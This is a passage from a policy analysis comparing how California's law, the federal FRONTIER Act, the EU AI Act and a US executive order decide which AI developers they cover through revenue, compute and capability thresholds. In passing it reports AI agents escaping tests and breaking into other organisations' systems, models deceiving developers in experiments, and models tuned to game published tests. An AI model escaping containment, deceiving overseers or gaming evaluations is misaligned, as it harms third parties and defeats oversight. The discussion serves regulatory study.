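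Anthropic would also have met both financial conditions during 2024, at least a year before it would have met California's. Over 2023 and 2024 together, it earned several hundred million dollars and spent about $2.8 billion on compute and infrastructure. Whether it had a model above 10^26 operations by then is not public.

The long window also makes coverage slow to end. Say Hazel opens a paid service in March 2028, earns $10 million a month and closes it at the end of August. By 1 August it has earned exactly $50 million, but the bill requires more than that, so it becomes large on 1 September. The March 2028 sales drop out of the calculation on 1 April 2031, and Hazel returns to the lowest tier after 31 months in the large tier, despite having had only six months of sales.

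This makes some forms of avoidance less useful. Delaying a contract from December to January gains a developer one month instead of a year. The licensing arrangement that kept Birch's revenue at $400 million a year would leave it far above the federal floor. A laboratory that wanted to avoid writing a framework could still keep its sales below $50 million over three years. That would hurt a company that wanted customers, but might be no sacrifice for one with patient investors and a long research programme.

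Anthropic's framework is less specific about timing. It refers to "annual" revenue and spending "per year" without choosing a calendar year or a rolling period. If a legislature used the previous calendar year, the delay would return, but it would matter less because a laboratory normally meets the spending test long before it has many customers.

### Duties that apply whatever a developer earns

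The July bill drops the draft's revenue floor, so every developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations would have some federal duties. Hazel would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count as incidents even if no one is injured, whereas California's definition generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. A laboratory that breaks the federal rule could pay up to $1 million for each day of violation. California's penalty clause applies only to large developers.

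The report that Hazel would have to publish with each released model is less useful. It must describe any risk assessments conducted under the developer's safety framework, but a developer in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework and so may have no assessments to describe. The rest of the report is mostly product information, such as languages and intended uses. If Hazel never offers its model to outsiders, it doesn't have to publish the report.

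The bill's strongest power also applies to developers in the lowest tier. If a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce may order its developer to stop or restrict training it, releasing it or using it in-house, regardless of the developer's revenue or spending.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. It then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings. Violations can cost $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

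An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and, unless the order exempted them, to later models trained largely on the original model's outputs (distillation). But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It probably wouldn't cover an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights, or a foreign company that copied the model on its own initiative.

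The Secretary can act only on known dangers, and the bill gives the government much less information about Hazel than about a large developer. Hazel files no regular summaries of in-house risks and has no outside auditor. Only very large developers have a licensed verifier, who must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The first warning about a laboratory in the lowest tier would probably come from its own incident report or from an employee.

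The bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, and an employee could use the same channel. But the July bill omits the June draft's section protecting whistleblowers. California's whistleblower protections may survive, since the bill displaces state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting but does not mention retaliation. An employee of a secretive laboratory in another state might have much less protection.

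### Thresholds that can rise but not fall

The FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary may raise any of them by regulation but may not lower them.

This is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction that the Under Secretary aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match today's 10^26 model with less than 3% of the compute by the time of the first two-year review. Even if the Under Secretary concluded that 10^26 was far too high, they would have no power to change it.

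The restriction is defensible because raising a threshold only relieves companies of duties, while lowering one imposes duties and penalties on companies that Congress chose to leave alone, a decision many legislators would want to make themselves. But the bill is meant to prevent catastrophes, and exempting a dangerous developer by mistake could do more harm than covering a harmless one. Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review the criteria every year, with safeguards against too much discretion, and doesn't limit the direction of change. Anthropic also expects that a capability test may become necessary as dangerous models take less compute to train.

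The power to raise thresholds could undo the bill's main improvement. After public comment and a delay of at least 180 days, the Under Secretary could increase the revenue floor for large developers from $50 million to $500 million without a vote in Congress. The safety framework requirement would then apply only to developers with both $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years. Because developers must meet both conditions, raising either one can remove some of them from the tier. Raising the revenue floor would not affect the lowest tier, which has none.

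States would have little room to fill the gap below the compute threshold. The bill forbids them to impose new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. For this purpose, it defines an AI developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. The bill would probably stop New York from requiring safety frameworks from developers of models above 10^25 operations, even though it places no duties of its own on those developers. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts something at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, and the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold alone makes it weaker than that.

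The office that would review the thresholds may also be weak. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, lists the Under Secretary's proposed duties, including licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and deciding when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new report. The bill creates the position in a one-sentence definition. It authorises no budget for the office, although the June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. Developers' fees would pay only for the registration system. An understaffed office could easily put the threshold reviews last.

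### The bill's progress

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the FRONTIER Act had six sponsors, three from each party, and went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. LegiScan listed no further action by early September. On 17 September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

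As of early December 2026, the bill still appears to be pending in the House. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The New York and Illinois laws, which use a $500 million revenue test, take effect on 1 January 2027.

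## The EU AI Act: compute and capability tests without a revenue floor

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", even if the developer has no income. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk.

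Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video. Its provider, normally the developer, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Systemic risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

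### How a model comes to have systemic risk

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to judge directly, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

The compute total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, according to Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act. The total covers work intended to improve the model before release, so it would probably include the compute DeepSeek used to train the specialist versions it merged into V4-Pro. California's wording is unclear about whether that compute would count.

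A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. Developers reserve computing time in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will pass. The Commission can therefore hear about a model months before it has users or revenue.

The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, the provider must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk. A developer might succeed if it had spent 2 × 10^25 operations on an inefficient run and produced a mediocre model. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, it rejects the argument and the classification stands.

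The Commission can also classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, taking into account seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

| Criterion | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| Size | Number of parameters |
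| Data | Quality or size of the training set, for example in tokens |
| Compute | Training operations, or estimates based on cost, time or energy |
| Inputs and outputs | Text, images, biological sequences and so on, and the state of the art for each |
| Capabilities | Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools |
| Market reach | High impact on the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
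| End users | Number of registered users |

The Annex gives the criteria no weights and sets no minimum for any of them. This lets the Commission respond to a surprising model, but a developer below the compute threshold cannot be sure of its status in advance. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must wait at least six months after the Commission designates its model before asking for a reassessment.

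Neither user count works well for open-weight models. A company that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own computers doesn't register with Moonshot, so ten thousand such companies might add nothing to the count. The Commission would have to rely on the other criteria or persuade hosting companies to report their customers.

Roughly, the European rule covers providers whose models either reach a compute threshold, now 10^25 operations, or match the most advanced models in capability or impact ("C or K" in the notation used for the American laws). A provider whose model reaches the compute threshold can avoid coverage by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. Neither condition depends on revenue, and the capability condition can cover developers whose models fall below the compute threshold.

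### Which of the missed developers it covers

CSIS cited estimates from May 2026 that put about eighteen models above 10^25 operations and three above 10^26. The lower threshold would cover at least one, and probably two, of the Chinese developers that California's law misses. The estimates below cover pretraining only.

| Model | Share of 10^25 operations | Likely position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
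| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | About 200%, if it used as much data as V4-Pro | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro | 97% | Presumed, once post-training counts |
| Alibaba's Qwen3, its largest open model of April 2025 | 50% | Covered only through its capabilities or a designation |
| DeepSeek's V3 | 33% | The same |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash | About 30% | The same |
| DeepSeek's V4-Flash | 25% | The same |

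Moonshot would have had to notify the Commission once it knew that K3 would pass 10^25 operations, whatever its revenue was at the time.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties. Providers of free and open-source models can avoid some of the ordinary documentation duties, but Moonshot probably wouldn't qualify, because the Commission's guidelines require a licence without significant restrictions on use. K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement.

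The duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and supplying a model free of charge can count. A provider outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the model's documentation and answers the authorities. The Commission can contact this representative, so it avoids the problem California would have in serving a lawsuit in Beijing. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would still be difficult.

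SSI is harder for the Act to reach because it has no product on any market. The Act has no revenue floor, but it applies only to models on the EU market and exempts research, testing and development before a model gets there. If SSI trained a model with 10^27 operations and used it only in its own offices in California and Israel, it would probably have no duties under these rules, though California would still require it to report serious incidents. If SSI offered a model with systemic risk in Europe, the Act would apply immediately, whereas California's revenue test can delay coverage by up to a year.

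### What small firms get

Small providers of systemic-risk models have the same basic duties as large ones, but get some relief in how they comply. The Act's recitals call for simplified methods that take account of a provider's size, and the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice lets small firms ask the Commission's AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

The EU's usual definition of a small or medium-sized company recreates some of the problems of a revenue threshold. A company qualifies if it has fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. With about fifty employees and no sales, SSI would probably qualify despite the $8 billion it has raised, because it needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. This mistake would harm the public less than California's exemption does, since SSI would still have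 to assess and reduce its model's risks.

Revenue also affects the size of a fine. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company taking in $1 billion a year, 3% is $30 million, thirty times California's maximum for one violation. A laboratory with no revenue could still be fined up to €15 million. The Act as adopted in 2024 did not extend its limit on small firms' fines to providers of general-purpose models. That limit is the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, so it would be zero for a firm with no turnover.

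### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents, test models itself, and order a provider to fix a problem or withdraw a model from the market. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, so the office must already have had some idea of who they were.

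The number of providers that have notified the Commission is not public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but it is unclear whether one exists yet. There is also no known case of the Commission designating a model below the compute threshold, so the power that would matter most for lean developers seems untested.

Providers can sign a code of practice to show how they comply with the Act. In September 2026, the official list of signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and SSI were not on the list. Signing is optional, but providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by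 other means that they do. None of the Chinese developers discussed here is on the list, so the Commission will have to get from each of them individually what it gets from signatories through the code.

The first publicly known cases concern two American signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name the providers. Whether any Chinese developer received or answered a request is not public.

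*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or January. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption protects the companies because both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could answer that a provider with models on the market must also manage the risks of its internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act does little to regulate a secretive laboratory's most dangerous work, even after the laboratory starts selling something.

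### The case against capability tests

The European rule uses capability to correct a compute test. A law could instead use capability alone, covering any developer whose model can, for example, give expert help with a biological weapon. A capability test fits the law's purpose better than a test of revenue, spending or compute, because it measures the danger directly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour a spending test, give several reasons against a capability test. If a dangerous test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason to avoid running the test or to keep the result secret. Losing that information could be serious, because the public depends heavily on developers for its knowledge of these risks. Some dangerous properties may also appear during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to measure and sometimes not yet settled. Experts also disagree about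 what the dangerous properties are. For instance, researchers have seen models deceive their developers in experiments, but dispute how well those experiments predict behaviour elsewhere.

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a law meant to help society understand these dangers should not depend on someone having already identified them. This is a strong objection to using capability as the only test, because a company would not have to give the public any information until someone had found the dangers that the information was supposed to reveal.

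The incentive to avoid testing would vary between companies. A large laboratory that sells coding tools has to measure its models' programming ability anyway, and that ability is closely related to skill at finding flaws in software. But a company could drop its tests for biological weapons capabilities without losing many customers. Some developers publish almost no such results even without this incentive. A badly designed capability test could discourage voluntary work such as Moonshot's evaluation of K3's hacking abilities.

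The EU AI Act itself gives providers a small incentive not to compare their models with the leading ones. A model with high-impact capabilities has systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and its provider is supposed to notify the Commission. A provider that never makes the comparison can more easily say it didn't know its model qualified. Above the threshold, providers have a reason to test, because they need good test results to contest the presumption that their model has high-impact capabilities.

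### Letting someone else do the testing

A law can avoid much of the problem by basing coverage on what outsiders find, because a company cannot hide a published model's abilities by declining to test for them. For example, the US government's testers at CAISI tested V4-Pro on hacking challenges that DeepSeek had left out of its own report. They didn't need DeepSeek's permission because anyone could download the weights.

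Government capability tests could therefore help most with open-weight developers, which revenue tests measure badly. If testers wait until a dangerous model is published, they are too late to stop it from spreading, but they could still bring its developer under the law before the next release and warn hosts and likely victims about the current one.

Testers need access to a closed model to evaluate it. The AI Office can now demand that access from providers on the EU market, but it needs experts to use it well. Before the enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is five times as many people as California's Department of Justice expected to need for SB 53, but a small number to judge eighteen models and look for dangerous ones below the threshold. The office has since used the European Commission's *Call for participants*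 to ask outside experts for advice on evaluators who work inside the companies.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that depending on developers has a further weakness, because they still partly decide what "frontier" and "safe" mean, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and the law doesn't make them disclose those decisions. A regulator that receives only the final scores can't tell whether a model failed to help with an attack because it was incapable or because the testers gave up early. CAISI and DeepSeek, using different tests, disagreed about how far V4-Pro was behind the frontier. If a law had set its threshold between their estimates, DeepSeek's coverage would have depended on who ran the tests.

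The scientific panel can prompt the EU to designate a model without relying on the companies or the Commission to identify it first. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They can request information and formally alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Most are academics serving part-time, so they are better placed to notice a surprising public model than to discover one inside a private laboratory. The Commission makes the final decision and may hesitate if a designation would anger a foreign government.

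A test of a finished model still comes too late to prevent theft during training, or harm the model does while its developer is using it in-house. Compute and planned spending are known earlier. This is the best argument for using a capability test as a backstop to a numerical threshold, as the EU does. The threshold covers the largest projects before anyone knows what their models can do, and the capability test can add a lean developer once its model has proved dangerous.

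### The American "covered frontier model"

The United States also has a federal capability test, but it imposes no duties. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing agencies to create a classified set of tests for AI models' hacking abilities and to set a level above which a model would be a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

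The order's definition contains no revenue, spending or compute figure. A laboratory like SSI could have a covered model before it had any customers, and a lean developer could have one no matter how little it spent on training. Because the government sets the tests, a developer has less control over the results than it would over those of its own evaluations.

But the scheme is voluntary, and the order says it authorises no compulsory licence or approval. Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A developer can avoid the government's tests by not taking part, which recreates the incentive that Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not meet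 its definition.

The detailed framework that officials completed in August seems to have changed the definition. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed at the White House, the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either of the last two conditions. The government does not plan to publish it (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). In September, people in the industry still didn't know exactly which models it covered, and one told Axios that the definition amounted to "you know what I mean" (another *Scoop* (2026)).

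The government has reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on published questions, and adversaries might learn from them which attacks the government fears. These reasons don't apply to the general definition. A small laboratory can check its revenue against California's $500 million threshold, but it can't plan around a document it isn't allowed to read. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers fear the framework will favour closed models with the government's apparent approval.

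Excluding open models also excludes most of the Chinese developers' best models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, saying the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, because it arranges cooperation before release and Chinese companies have little reason to cooperate. That is a fair defence of a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't explain why the framework should exclude an American developer that wants its open model tested before publication, since testing after publication would be too late to prevent the model from spreading.

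### A fixed danger level or a moving frontier

Legislators who choose a capability test also have to decide whether to compare a model with a fixed level of danger or with its competitors. The EU's main definition compares it with the most advanced models. As those improve, a model with unchanged abilities can stop qualifying, even though it is as useful to an attacker as before. DeepSeek might even cite its eight-month lag to contest the presumption for V4-Pro, arguing that the model no longer matches the most advanced ones. The Commission could reply that the lag is small or that V4-Pro's reach gives it an equivalent impact, but the Act doesn't say how far a model must lag to fall outside the definition.

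A fixed capability level avoids this. A model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would be covered whether it was the best in the world or the fiftieth. But as training became cheaper, the number of covered developers would keep growing, and could come to include many universities and start-ups. A mandatory full safety programme could cost each of them more than training the model. A legislature could limit their duties to the specific danger, for instance by requiring a developer to test for that ability and add safeguards before publishing the weights.

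The European Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold and add benchmarks, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object. The Commission says any update would aim to keep singling out the most advanced models. That could mean raising the threshold as leading developers use more compute, even while models trained with less compute become more dangerous. The rule would then cover the developers of those models only if the Commission designated the models.

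The proposals from Anthropic and ARI both start with compute and financial thresholds and leave capability tests for later. The delay gives testers time to agree on methods, but until then a developer like DeepSeek stays outside those rules unless the compute threshold is low enough to cover it.
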